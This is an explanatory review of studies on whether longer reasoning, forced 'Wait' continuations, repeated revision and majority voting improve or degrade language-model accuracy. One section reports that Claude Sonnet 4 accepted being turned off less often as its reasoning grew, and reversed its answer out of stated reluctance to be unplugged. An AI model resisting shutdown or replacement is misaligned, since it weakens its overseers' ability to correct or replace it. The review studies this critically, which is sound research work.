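Adding "Wait" had a much less regular effect. The accuracy of s1 rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. Earlier, its accuracy had stayed fairly steady, although with the second "Wait" it solved one problem it had previously missed and missed another it had previously solved.

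Wu then ran the other four models three times each, but one of DeepSeek-V3's runs produced nonsense and does not count. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | No "Wait" | One "Wait" | Two "Wait"s | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 70.0 |
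| r1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 98.9 |

The largest gain, 3.3 points, amounts to three more correct answers in 90 attempts. The models often did not reconsider their answers. After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 86.7% of the time, sometimes after generating a promise to check it. Wu added "Wait" to a complete response and sent the whole conversation back to the model, so this test is closer to asking for a revision than to blocking the end-of-thinking marker in the middle of a chain of thought.

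### A rise followed by a large fall

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) pushed three small models much further past their usual stopping points on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. The models had 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters and had been trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

They controlled the budget in two main ways. In the first, they varied only how many times they added "Wait", and the model could think up to its limit of 32,000 tokens. In the second, they fixed the exact number of thinking tokens at seven budgets between 256 and 16,384. They added "Wait" if the model stopped thinking before the target, and ended the thinking as soon as it reached the target. With the first method, accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on all three benchmarks. The second method also produced declines at large budgets.

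The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the clearest result, on GSM8K. When it stopped by itself, it used 385 thinking tokens on average and solved 82.2% of the 1,320 problems. Appending "Wait" raised accuracy to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, but appending it more times lowered accuracy to 70.3% at 15,980. Both changes are too large to be explained by chance. With 95% margins that treat the scores as independent, the gain is 5.1 ± 2.7 points and the fall is 17.0 ± 3.1 points.

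Wu's explanation doesn't cover this rise either. The starting point of 385 tokens is where the model stopped on its own, so the extra correct answers came from longer thinking, not from lifting a limit. The model may have been stopping too early on these problems.

The evidence is weaker on the other benchmarks. On MATH-500, the same model scored 83.2% without forcing, gained 1.5 points with it, and then fell to 78.3% at about 16,000 tokens. The gain amounts to seven or eight problems, which is well within sampling error. The final score is 4.9 points below the unforced score, which is about the margin of error for the difference between two independent scores, although a paired test might detect the drop. The AIME results are also weak evidence because a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

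Fixing the exact number of thinking tokens can itself cause wrong answers. One of Ghosal and colleagues' examples of harmful extra thinking is a request to simplify √242. At 256 tokens the model correctly answers 11√2. At 2,048 tokens the software cuts off its thinking partway through factorising 242, just after "2 *", and this leads the model to answer 2. Their other examples look more like the model changing its answer on its own. In one, it reaches the correct answer of 40 kittens several times, then writes that it has spent enough time on the problem and answers 33.

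### The variance explanation

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that each "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied, and that this alone could produce a rise followed by a fall. To illustrate, they treat an answer as a point y on a number line. The model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The reward for an answer is also a bell curve, with standard deviation w, centred on the best answer. The distance between the two centres is d.

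The expected reward is the integral of the reward curve multiplied by the answer distribution. To evaluate it, treat the reward curve as a second probability distribution, independent of the first. The integral is then the probability density that a draw from one equals a draw from the other, or in other words that their difference is zero. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Here its mean is d and its variance is S = s² + w², so

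Expected reward = 1/√(2πS) × exp(−d²/(2S))

Spreading the answers more widely makes the exponential term larger, because more of them land near the best answer, but it makes the first term smaller, because the same total probability is spread over a wider range. Differentiating the logarithm of the expected reward with respect to S gives (d² − S)/(2S²). The expected reward rises with S until S = d², where s² = d² − w², and then falls. If d is no greater than w, it never rises. The table shows both cases with w = 1.

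| Spread of the answers, s | Expected reward, answers centred 3 units away (d = 3) | Expected reward, answers centred on the best answer (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.357 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.282 |
| 2.83 | 0.081 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

In the middle column, the answers stay centred in the wrong place, yet the reward increases eightfold before falling. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains from "Wait" come largely from randomness rather than better reasoning.

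### Whether the early gain is an illusion

The formula shows that greater variety could cause a peak, but not that it caused this one. The formula assumes that the centre of the answers stays fixed, and the centre moves when a model finds its own mistake.

Ghosal and colleagues support their account by measuring entropy, which is zero when all sampled answers are the same and grows as they become more varied. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as thinking grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 as accuracy improved slightly at first, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell to 78.3%. This fits the variance account, but a model that fell into loops or lost track of the problem would also give more varied answers.

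The last pair of figures is also hard to believe if entropy is calculated over final answers. With 78.3% of answers right, an average entropy of 3.0 bits would require about 1,300 different, equally likely wrong answers to each problem. (If the entropy is in nats, which use natural logarithms, the number is about 90,000.) The measure probably treats differently worded responses as different answers, in which case it partly reflects wording.

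The variance account also has trouble explaining the size of the gain on GSM8K. The model began with 17.8% of its answers wrong and gained 5.1 points, so at least 29% of the wrong answers became right. Random guessing among the possible numbers would almost never produce the right one. The variance account could still work if the right answer was often the model's second most likely answer, because slightly more randomness would then be enough to produce it.

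Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens, makes answers more varied without any extra thinking. Wu raised it from 0.7 to about 2 in four models, and initial accuracy on the AIME fell in all of them, from 13.3% to zero in one case. This test is crude, because so much randomness also disrupts the reasoning, and a smaller increase might have helped. A better test would check whether the model's most common answer to each problem is right more often after one "Wait", which should not happen if only the variety has grown.

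"Illusion" would be the wrong word even if variety were the whole cause. Ghosal and colleagues measured average accuracy, so someone who asks the model a question once is more likely to get a right answer at 1,100 tokens than at 385. Average accuracy differs from coverage, the chance that at least one of many answers is right, which greater variety can raise without making a typical answer any better.

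### Answers that models abandon after getting them right

In the experiment on DeepSeek-R1-32B and the AIME described earlier, Zhou and colleagues followed each problem as the budget grew. They read 80 cases in which the model went from a right answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one such case, it correctly counted 220 arrangements at 4,000 tokens, then decided it had overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, it tried a second valid method and made a mistake carrying it out. In the remaining ten, its reasoning had become repetitive and unfocused.

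These cases show how forcing a model to keep thinking can make it abandon a right answer. The study doesn't reliably estimate how often this happens because, as noted earlier, its tally of changed answers is impossible for 60 problems.

Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SUBTOKENTEST*, found a peak in performance on a very different kind of task. Their benchmark tests whether models can handle individual characters, which is difficult because a token usually contains several. They used the exact-token method on the 7-billion-parameter model from Ghosal and colleagues' study, with tasks such as writing out the complementary strand of a DNA sequence. Performance rose between 256 and 512 tokens, stayed level between 1,024 and 2,048, and fell significantly at larger budgets.

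The curve plots similarity to the correct answer rather than accuracy. Similarity is one minus the ratio of the single-character edits needed to correct the answer to the length of the longer sequence. In the main benchmark results, this model got none of the sequence tasks completely right and had an average similarity of 0.17, so the curve shows wrong answers getting closer to the correct ones and then further from them. When the model chose its own length, it used 2,247 tokens on average, so the fall begins at about the point where budget forcing stops shortening the thinking and starts prolonging it. The fall is not inherent to the task, since OpenAI's o4-mini got 86% of the same kind of task exactly right with 1,447 tokens at low effort, and 98% with 3,768 tokens at high effort.

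### What forced thinking can tell us about unforced thinking

Budget forcing adds a word the model did not choose after it has decided to stop. If performance then declines, the cause could be the extra thinking or the strange text that prompts it. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) supports the second possibility. In a test it describes, researchers repeatedly added "Wait, let me continue thinking" after Qwen3-4B-Instruct had finished. The model improved modestly on mathematics but got worse on FrontierScience, a science benchmark. After the first few additions it rarely changed its answer, and later it often repeated itself. The researchers attribute these problems to text unlike anything the model saw in training, particularly since it had already given a final answer.

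Whether "Wait" helps may also depend on why the model stopped. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a long input made two models reason more briefly about olympiad problems. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of that reasoning made both models more accurate. *SkillFactory* (2025) let three versions of a model think for 4,096 tokens and then prompted another attempt. All three gained between 1.2 and 5.3 points on Countdown, a number puzzle, while the changes on an acronym task ranged from −2.3 to +1.9. Some of the gains came from the prompt breaking models out of a loop.

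A model that chooses its own length can keep improving far beyond the budgets at which models forced to continue decline. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B increasing token limits on 60 AIME problems, without adding "Wait". Accuracy rose from almost zero at 4,000 tokens to 65.4% at 32,000 and 78.8% at 64,000. Much of this rise came from finishing more answers, since the limit still cut off a third of them at 32,000 tokens. But the model did need the long reasoning on AIME, because making it answer after 4,000 tokens raised accuracy by only 8.9 points. Doing the same on GPQA Diamond added 56.2 points, so there the model had often worked out an answer long before it would have stopped.

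Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained a version of this model with reinforcement learning, giving no reward to attempts that didn't finish within 4,000 tokens. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the trained version used only about 5,000 and scored 30.2 points below the original. The researchers then deleted its end marker and its answer, added "Wait", and repeated this up to four times. The model wrote about 2,600 more tokens, but its accuracy did not change on AIME and rose by only 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on a programming benchmark. A plateau under budget forcing can therefore reflect how a model was trained to use its tokens, while a closely related model still gains from thinking several times as long.

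Declines can also happen without forced continuation. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports MATH-500 scores for Qwen3-1.7B when software makes the model answer after a set number of thinking tokens and never adds "Wait". The compressed version below stores its weights at much lower precision to fit into 0.52 GB.

| Accuracy (%) when thinking stops at | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
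| Full-precision model | 74.2 | 77.0 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| A compressed version | 40.2 | 43.6 | 45.8 | 42.6 | 37.2 |

The compressed version loses 8.6 points after its peak, more than the 6-point margin of error for the difference between two independent scores. The software prompts the model for an answer at every budget, so missing final answers cannot explain the loss. Compression has damaged this model, so the result is weak evidence about undamaged models, and the full-precision version keeps improving over the same range.

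Zhou and colleagues argue that forcing did not cause the decline they found, because long answers were equally inaccurate when the model wrote them unprompted. For natural answers, accuracy fell from 54.2% at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to 47.3% at 12,000 to 16,000, and accuracy for forced answers was within a point of these figures. But the natural answers come from different problems, and the longest ones come mostly from the hardest problems. The figures are also doubtful because they imply an overall accuracy of about 55% on 560 problems, 500 of them from MATH-500, while the same model scores 94.3% on MATH-500 in Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison.

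The continuation experiment by Zhou, Rong and Lin is therefore still the best evidence that unforced thinking can turn right answers into wrong ones. A small model lost 3.6 points when it continued from a right answer. The 17-point fall in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment is much larger, even though it is a net figure.

### Repeated revision without outside feedback

Like a model that continues after "Wait", a model that revises a finished answer has to judge its own work with no new information. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* cites research from 2024 that documented failures of this kind of self-correction. A paper by Huang and colleagues from that year is titled *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

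Outside feedback solves this problem if it stops the model from changing right answers. When Yang and colleagues added a perfect checker to the repeated revisions described earlier, accuracy rose to 100%. In the earlier worked example, the model started at 50% accuracy and reached 63.4% after ten rounds. It would have reached 82.6% over the same rounds if it had never changed a right answer to a wrong one.

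Without a checker, revision can still do more harm than good. *MatSciBench* (2025) reports on five models that answered materials science questions and then revised their answers without a separate thinking stage. Revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better, and lowered accuracy by 2.1%. A split that uneven is very unlikely to be chance, even allowing for some overlap between models that answer the same questions. When a right answer became wrong, it was usually because the model found a mistake that was not there (69.6% of cases). Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, which would make sense if the models had more right answers to lose on the easy questions.

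Other models do gain from revision. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), groups of agents running the same model each revised their own answers to GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Over three rounds, coverage, the share of problems that at least one agent solved, rose from 39.7% to 70.0% to 70.3% for one model, from 57.0% to 66.0% to 67.0% for a second, and from 45.3% to 53.7% to 54.7% for a third. The average agent may have improved less than coverage did, but even coverage rose by at most one percentage point in the last round.

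*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found a similar pattern in average accuracy across six benchmarks, using a method that learns where in a chain of thought to insert a request for correction. The first round brought most of the gain for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. When each new answer always replaced the old one, Qwen3-4B improved through three rounds. Qwen3-8B peaked at the second and declined slightly at the third, but stayed above its first-round score. When a rule decided whether to accept each new answer, the first round gave better results than simple replacement, and later rounds brought no further gain.

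## Tasks built so that longer reasoning gives worse answers

The experiments in the previous section pushed models past their usual stopping points, mostly on standard benchmarks. Gema and colleagues designed new problems for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looking for ones that a model answers well at once but worse after long reasoning. They tested nine models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

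### Three ways to vary the length of reasoning

In the controlled setup, the researchers gave each model a budget, such as 1,024 or 16,384 thinking tokens, added a phrase such as "think harder", and told it in capitals that it must use all its tokens. They ran the OpenAI models at low, medium and high effort instead. For a budget of zero, they switched thinking off and told the model to answer directly, which was not possible with the OpenAI models. Models wrote more when asked for more, but the relationship was loose.

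The natural setup is the ranking of five freely written answers by length described earlier, which cannot show whether length causes errors.

A third setup, called "cautioned", requested a token budget but told the model it did not have to use the whole budget. This is a useful check on the controlled setup, where an instruction to use thousands of tokens on a trivial question may itself suggest that the question is harder than it looks. The paper calls all three setups "overthinking", meaning long reasoning whether or not accuracy falls.

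### Counting two objects among distractors

Each counting question names two objects, adds one to five irrelevant statements (distractors), and asks how many objects there are. The answer is always 2. In one example, you have a board game and a video game. There is a 13% probability that they come from abroad and a 61% probability that they were presents from particular people. A friend thinks it highly unlikely that you have more than 38 games and highly likely that the number is even. The task is to "calculate" how many games you have.

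With a reasoning budget of zero tokens, Claude Opus 4 wrote a few lines of working and answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it also reached 2 and wrote that it was probably overcomplicating the problem. It then wrote that such precise percentages might be a hint, looked for an even number below 38 that was related to them, and found 26, which is twice 13. It returned to the plain reading, went back to the percentages, and finally answered 26. The reason it gave was that the word "calculate" meant it should use the numbers.

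There were 2,500 questions with mathematical distractors like these and 2,500 with Python snippets that suggested other ways of counting. The table gives the results for the three models that Gema and colleagues discuss most.

| Distractors and setup | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical, controlled | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Stayed near 100% | No clear trend |
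| Mathematical, natural | Similar fall | Slight fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Python, controlled | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Rose | No significant change |
| Python, natural | Smaller fall | Rose with one distractor, no steady trend with more | Changes within the error bars |

The evidence of a real decline is strongest for the Claude models. With mathematical distractors, all three lost accuracy in the controlled, natural and cautioned setups, so neither the instruction to use every token nor the selection of long answers can fully explain the loss. Sonnet 3.7 declined with a single distractor, while Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 declined only with several.

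DeepSeek R1 falls the most, by 40 points, which is far too much to be chance with 500 questions at each number of distractors. But the fall appears only when the researchers rank answers by observed length. They also ran a copy of R1 compressed to 4 bits per weight, and the compression may have contributed to the decline, as it did in the ThinkBit results.

Other models stayed level or improved. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B gained accuracy on the mathematical version between no reasoning and a short chain of thought, then plateaued, although both declined in the natural setup. One reason o3 stayed stable may be that it never wrote as much on these questions as Opus 4 did. On the Python version, o3 improved with effort but remained less accurate than Opus 4, even after Opus 4's decline.

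The type of distractor also mattered, and percentages and code that looked like material for a calculation did a lot of harm. Gema and colleagues also tried statements about AI alignment, cognitive biases and philosophy, including one that 90% of models agree with a user who wrongly puts the total at 4. With these statements, accuracy stayed nearly perfect at every reasoning length, falling by at most about 2 points.

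### Questions that resemble famous paradoxes

In their reasoning, the models seemed to treat any question phrased like a mathematical puzzle as needing a complicated solution. To test this, Gema and colleagues wrote 812 trivial questions that resemble well-known paradoxes. One describes a room of *n* people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are (the answer is 1).

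Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as their reasoning budgets grew. They typically began by noting that the question resembled the Birthday Paradox or another famous problem, then applied the solution to that problem. Adding unrelated distractors tended to raise accuracy in the controlled setup, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues think the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so the model answered the question it was asked.

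Newer models make the same kind of mistake without any extended thinking. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor et al., 2026) changed a few words in each of 30 popular riddles so that the straightforward answer was right. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no trick to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. The 100 human participants showed the reverse pattern, averaging 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions.

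Fascendini and colleagues also tested how well each model could recite a riddle from its opening words. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. Thinking mode was off throughout, so models can make this error without a long chain of thought. The experiment did not test whether more thinking would correct the error or, as with the paradoxes, make it more common.

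### Predicting grades from study habits

The next task uses a public dataset about students. The model predicts each student's grade on a scale of 0 to 10, using their gender, stress level and daily hours of study, sleep, socialising, exercise and extracurricular activities. Gema and colleagues scored the predictions for 500 students by root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

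Study time is by far the best predictor of actual grades, with a correlation of 0.73. Without reasoning, Opus 4's predictions depended mainly on study time. As the reasoning budget grew, they followed study time less and sleep and stress more, and the error increased. Sleep and stress are called spurious features because they seem relevant but are weak predictors of grades in this dataset.

One student studied for 6.2 hours a day and had a grade of 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 with no reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. In both chains of thought, it flagged the student's 6.4 hours of sleep and, above all, nine hours of daily exercise as possible problems.

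That worry is understandable, because in each of the four student records that the paper prints in full, the five activities add up to exactly 24 hours, which leaves no time for classes or meals. The exercise figure looks like the hours left over after the other four activities rather than a measurement. A teacher who believed that a student exercised for nine hours a day might also predict a low grade, so part of this decline may come from taking strange data at face value.

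The trend was also far from universal. In the controlled setup, Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini declined most clearly, while Qwen3-32B improved. In the natural setup, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly declined. The trend for DeepSeek R1 is hard to interpret because the model sometimes gave the student's identification number instead of a grade. The researchers capped such errors at 1,000, but a single one in 1,500 predictions would still raise the average error by at least two-thirds of a grade point.

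Examples in the prompt largely solved the problem because they gave the models something to check their ideas against, which extra thinking alone could not do. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model became more accurate, and the decline disappeared in all except o3-mini. The models typically looked for the most similar student and predicted a similar grade.

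This fix depends on having suitable examples. Gema and colleagues made another version of the data in which students who studied more had higher grades overall but lower grades within each subgroup. The prediction error was 0.2 to 0.25 when the examples came from the student's own subgroup and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different one. The higher error stayed in that range as reasoning grew from 100 to 20,000 tokens, so longer reasoning did not help the models detect that the examples came from the wrong subgroup.

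### Logic puzzles on which the two setups disagree

Zebra puzzles describe people standing in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, favourite flower and so on, and give clues for working out who has what. Gema and colleagues used 200 of them from an existing benchmark. The largest have eight people with eight characteristics each. The researchers estimate that filling in all 64 cells of the grid takes about 6,400 tokens without backtracking, so the larger token budgets were sufficient.

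On these puzzles, mentioned earlier, all nine models became less accurate as observed reasoning length increased, but none did as the assigned budget increased. The shortest and longest answers to one puzzle show how error can increase with length. The task is to find where the Tennessee Titans supporter stands. The clues put a squash player immediately to the left of someone who likes fishing, who is immediately to the left of the Titans supporter. They also establish that person 6 likes dancing and person 7 plays tennis.

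The shortest answer, with 6,205 tokens of reasoning, correctly put the three at positions 6, 7 and 8. The longest, with 21,774 tokens, included the same arrangement but rejected it because person 6 already had dancing and person 7 already had tennis. But dancing is a hobby and squash is a sport, so person 6 can have both. Person 7 can also have both tennis, a sport, and fishing, a hobby. The reasoning even included the fact that person 6 still needed a sport and person 7 a hobby. The model then tried other arrangements and answered 5.

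In this case, a false contradiction led the model to search further, so the mistake caused at least some of the answer's length. Gema and colleagues found that in long answers, models often tested too many hypotheses and questioned sound deductions. They suggest that requesting a set reasoning budget may prevent this.

In the cautioned setup, o3-mini and o4-mini lost accuracy as the suggested budget grew, although the researchers report that both improved when ordered to use every token. Because the researchers assigned these budgets, the selection of bad attempts cannot explain the loss. The difference between the two setups suggests that a small change in the instructions can reverse a trend on these puzzles.

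Irrelevant clues may affect accuracy here too. Accuracy for o3 rose with its budget only on the eight-person puzzles, which have no irrelevant clues, unlike those with five to seven people. The eight-person puzzles are also the largest, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the clues.

### Stated willingness to be turned off

Gema and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning changes models' answers to questions about themselves. They used 15 sets of questions that Perez and colleagues had published to test for traits relevant to AI safety, such as seeking power or resisting correction. One set, Survival Instinct, has 953 questions, each with two possible answers. A typical question is whether the model would mind being turned off.

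As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at 71 to 72% for DeepSeek R1. Counting one answer per question, the margin of error is 4.4 points for Sonnet 4's change and 3.9 points for o3's, so Sonnet 4's fall is well outside sampling error and o3's rise is barely outside it.

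Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the question, for example by denying any "sense of self-preservation". With the largest reasoning budget, it often wrote about reluctance to stop interacting with people. In one question, the model's developers have built a better assistant and will unplug the model. With 1,024 tokens, Sonnet 4 accepted being unplugged because users would get better help. With 16,384 tokens, it first chose the same answer for the same reason, then wrote that "upon deeper reflection" it felt some reluctance, and changed its answer.

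The instruction to use every token may have contributed to reversals like this one, since a model that has already answered must keep writing. Gema and colleagues report results on the safety tasks only for the controlled setup, so their results don't show how much of the change came from the instruction and how much from reasoning itself.

The fall may also reflect less consistent answers rather than a stronger preference. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about disconnection and got a different response nearly every time. They also found that responses to open-ended safety questions varied more on questions that prompted longer reasoning. A model that chose between two answers at random would accept being turned off half the time, which is close to 47%.

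The test measures what a model says when asked a hypothetical question, and Sonnet 4 often added that its apparent preference might not be genuine. Showing a change in behaviour would require experiments that measure what a model does when someone tries to shut it down.

Most results on the other 14 sets were flat or noisy. On some questions about accepting changes to their goals, several models gave fewer of the desired answers once they began to reason, but further reasoning made little difference. Gema and colleagues single out one other decline, by o3-mini on a test of preference for short-term reward, but they could not read its reasoning. A safety test at a single reasoning budget would have missed Sonnet 4's change, but these results don't support a general claim that longer reasoning makes models less safe.

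### Benchmarks that showed no decline

Gema and colleagues found no decline on GSM8K, MultiArith, ASDiv or GSM-IC, four sets of school arithmetic problems. GSM-IC adds irrelevant information to GSM8K problems, and the researchers chose the items with the most confusing additions. Even these distractors are simpler than those in the counting task, where the irrelevant statements look harder than the question.

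This check covered only Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, whose reasoning stayed below 1,000 tokens even at the largest budgets. Ghosal and colleagues found a decline on GSM8K only beyond that length. The arithmetic results therefore show that these three models can receive a large budget without harm because they don't use it, but not what would happen if they wrote 10,000 tokens about each problem.

The same three models were also tested on nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Most results were flat or improved with longer reasoning. On one task, which asks for an unexpected ending to a familiar phrase, Sonnet 4 was less accurate with reasoning than without it, but longer reasoning did not lower its accuracy further. Evidently, worse performance by larger models on a task is a poor predictor of whether longer reasoning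 will reduce accuracy on it.

### Distractors in more realistic inputs

Real prompts often contain irrelevant material, such as search results that match a question's topic but do not help answer it. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distractors to eleven existing datasets. Passages that a language model had written to sound relevant without changing the right answer did the most harm, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0.

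Lee and colleagues then followed the natural setup and ranked five answers to each question by length. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on BBQ, a test of social bias, and on a set of hard reasoning problems, but more accurate on Musique, which requires combining facts from several documents, and on simulated customer service for a shop. With distractors, longer answers were less accurate for every model and dataset in the comparison. This is the closest replication of the original finding on more natural tasks, but it too observed length rather than controlling it, so it can't establish that longer reasoning caused the lower accuracy.

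*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models that reason about pictures, again with five ranked answers. Irrelevant objects in the picture lowered accuracy at every length, though the answers stayed about as long as before. Irrelevant sentences in the question made answers both longer and less accurate. Bae and colleagues tried to control the length of reasoning through the prompt, but this did not work, so they could not test whether the added length itself lowered accuracy.

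Switching thinking on or off avoids the confounding that comes with comparing responses by observed length. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) makes this comparison with DistractionIF, a benchmark that tests whether models ignore stray instructions inside reference text. Thinking consistently lowered the scores of Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters. Larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, followed a different trend. The results suggest that thinking caused the drop in the smaller models, but an on/off comparison cannot show whether accuracy keeps falling as thinking gets longer.

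### From designed failures to everyday use

Gema and colleagues searched for tasks on which longer reasoning gives worse answers, so the share of their tasks that show a decline can't be used to estimate how common declines are in ordinary work. They acknowledge that most of the tasks are synthetic. Such tasks can establish that a failure exists and what triggers it, because the experimenter can change one feature at a time. For example, it would be very difficult to compare the effects of mathematical and philosophical distractors using real user requests.

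Estimating how often longer reasoning gives worse answers requires tasks that were not chosen because they show this decline. Hägele and colleagues used two such benchmarks, GPQA and SWE-bench (a set of real software problems), and split many attempts at each problem into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves had similar average scores. This suggests that the result from the Zebra puzzles, where longer attempts did worse in all nine models, does not carry over to reasoning or coding in general.

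Longer reasoning can also hurt performance on ordinary tasks that need little reasoning. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, compared models' immediate answers with their answers when asked to think step by step. All seven Qwen models in the main results improved on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, by as much as 20 points. Six of the seven got worse on RealWorldQA, which mainly tests whether a model can see where things are in a photograph. Those losses were between 2 and 4.5 points, small enough that some could be chance, though their consistency across models makes a real effect more likely. Sammani and colleagues found that models attend less and less to the image as they write, which would explain why longer answers to questions about a picture's contents are more likely to be wrong.

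No one appears to have published a rerun of Gema and colleagues' original tasks on the frontier models of 2026. The questions are public and marked for exclusion from training data, but a developer might still train a model on them by accident or learn from the paper which failures to correct. A convincing test on current models would therefore need both the old questions and new ones of the same kind, with budgets large enough to make the models write at length.

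## Drawing more answers and choosing among them

A model can also use more computation by answering the same question several times from scratch. Unlike a model that continues after "Wait", it doesn't see its earlier attempts, so its tenth answer is as likely to be right as its first. The scaling curve can still rise, flatten or fall, depending on how the software chooses one answer and what the experimenter counts as success.

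### Coverage can only rise

Coverage, or pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is right. If each answer is right with probability p, all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so coverage for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. One more answer adds p(1 − p)^k, which shrinks as k grows but is never negative. Coverage can therefore show diminishing returns but not a decline, no matter how badly a system chooses among the answers.

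Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem. To estimate coverage, they drew N answers, counted the c right ones, and calculated the chance that a random set of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250 attempts.

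Across many models and tasks, Brown and colleagues fit coverage with exp(ak^b), where a and b are constants. This curve approaches its ceiling more slowly than the formula for a single problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) credits Schaeffer and colleagues with the explanation that success rates vary widely between problems and some are extremely low.

Tests can often check a program automatically, so higher coverage gives users more working programs. Most mathematics problems have no such test. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 128 problems from MATH, the source of MATH-500, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 answers per problem to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% with whichever of three methods for choosing a final answer improved most.

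Coverage can also level off. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* reports that some hard questions stay unsolved however many answers a model gives at one temperature, and that the model solves different questions at different temperatures. A plateau in coverage may therefore be due to the sampling settings as well as the model.

### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common answer. Suppose a benchmark has only two-option questions, and a model has a 0.9 probability of answering correctly on half of them and a 0.45 probability on the other half. The table gives percentages.

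| Answers drawn | Vote is right, easier questions | Vote is right, harder questions | Average accuracy of the vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 45.0 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 42.5 | 69.9 | 91.6 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 40.7 | 69.9 | 97.5 |
| 7 | 99.7 | 39.2 | 69.4 | 99.2 |
| 9 | 99.9 | 37.9 | 68.9 | 99.8 |

Accuracy rises and then falls as the vote grows, although individual answers get no worse. Each answer to a harder question is still right 45% of the time, but a larger vote more reliably picks the likelier option, which for these questions is the wrong one. With 101 votes, average accuracy is about 58%. It approaches 50% as more votes are added, because the vote eventually gets every easier question right and every harder one wrong. Coverage keeps rising, but random guessing would also reach 99.8% coverage after nine tries at a two-option question.

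The gains come first because voting soon has little left to improve on the easier questions. Going from one vote to three gains 7.2 points on the easier questions and loses 2.5 on the harder ones, while going from five to seven gains 0.6 and loses 1.5. The first section describes this mixture of quick gains and slow losses.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derived the number of votes at which the gains and losses balance. If a share α of the questions are easier, with success probability p₁, and the rest have success probability p₂, accuracy peaks near

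K* = 2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

In the example, K* is about 4.1, which fits the nearly equal scores at three and five votes.

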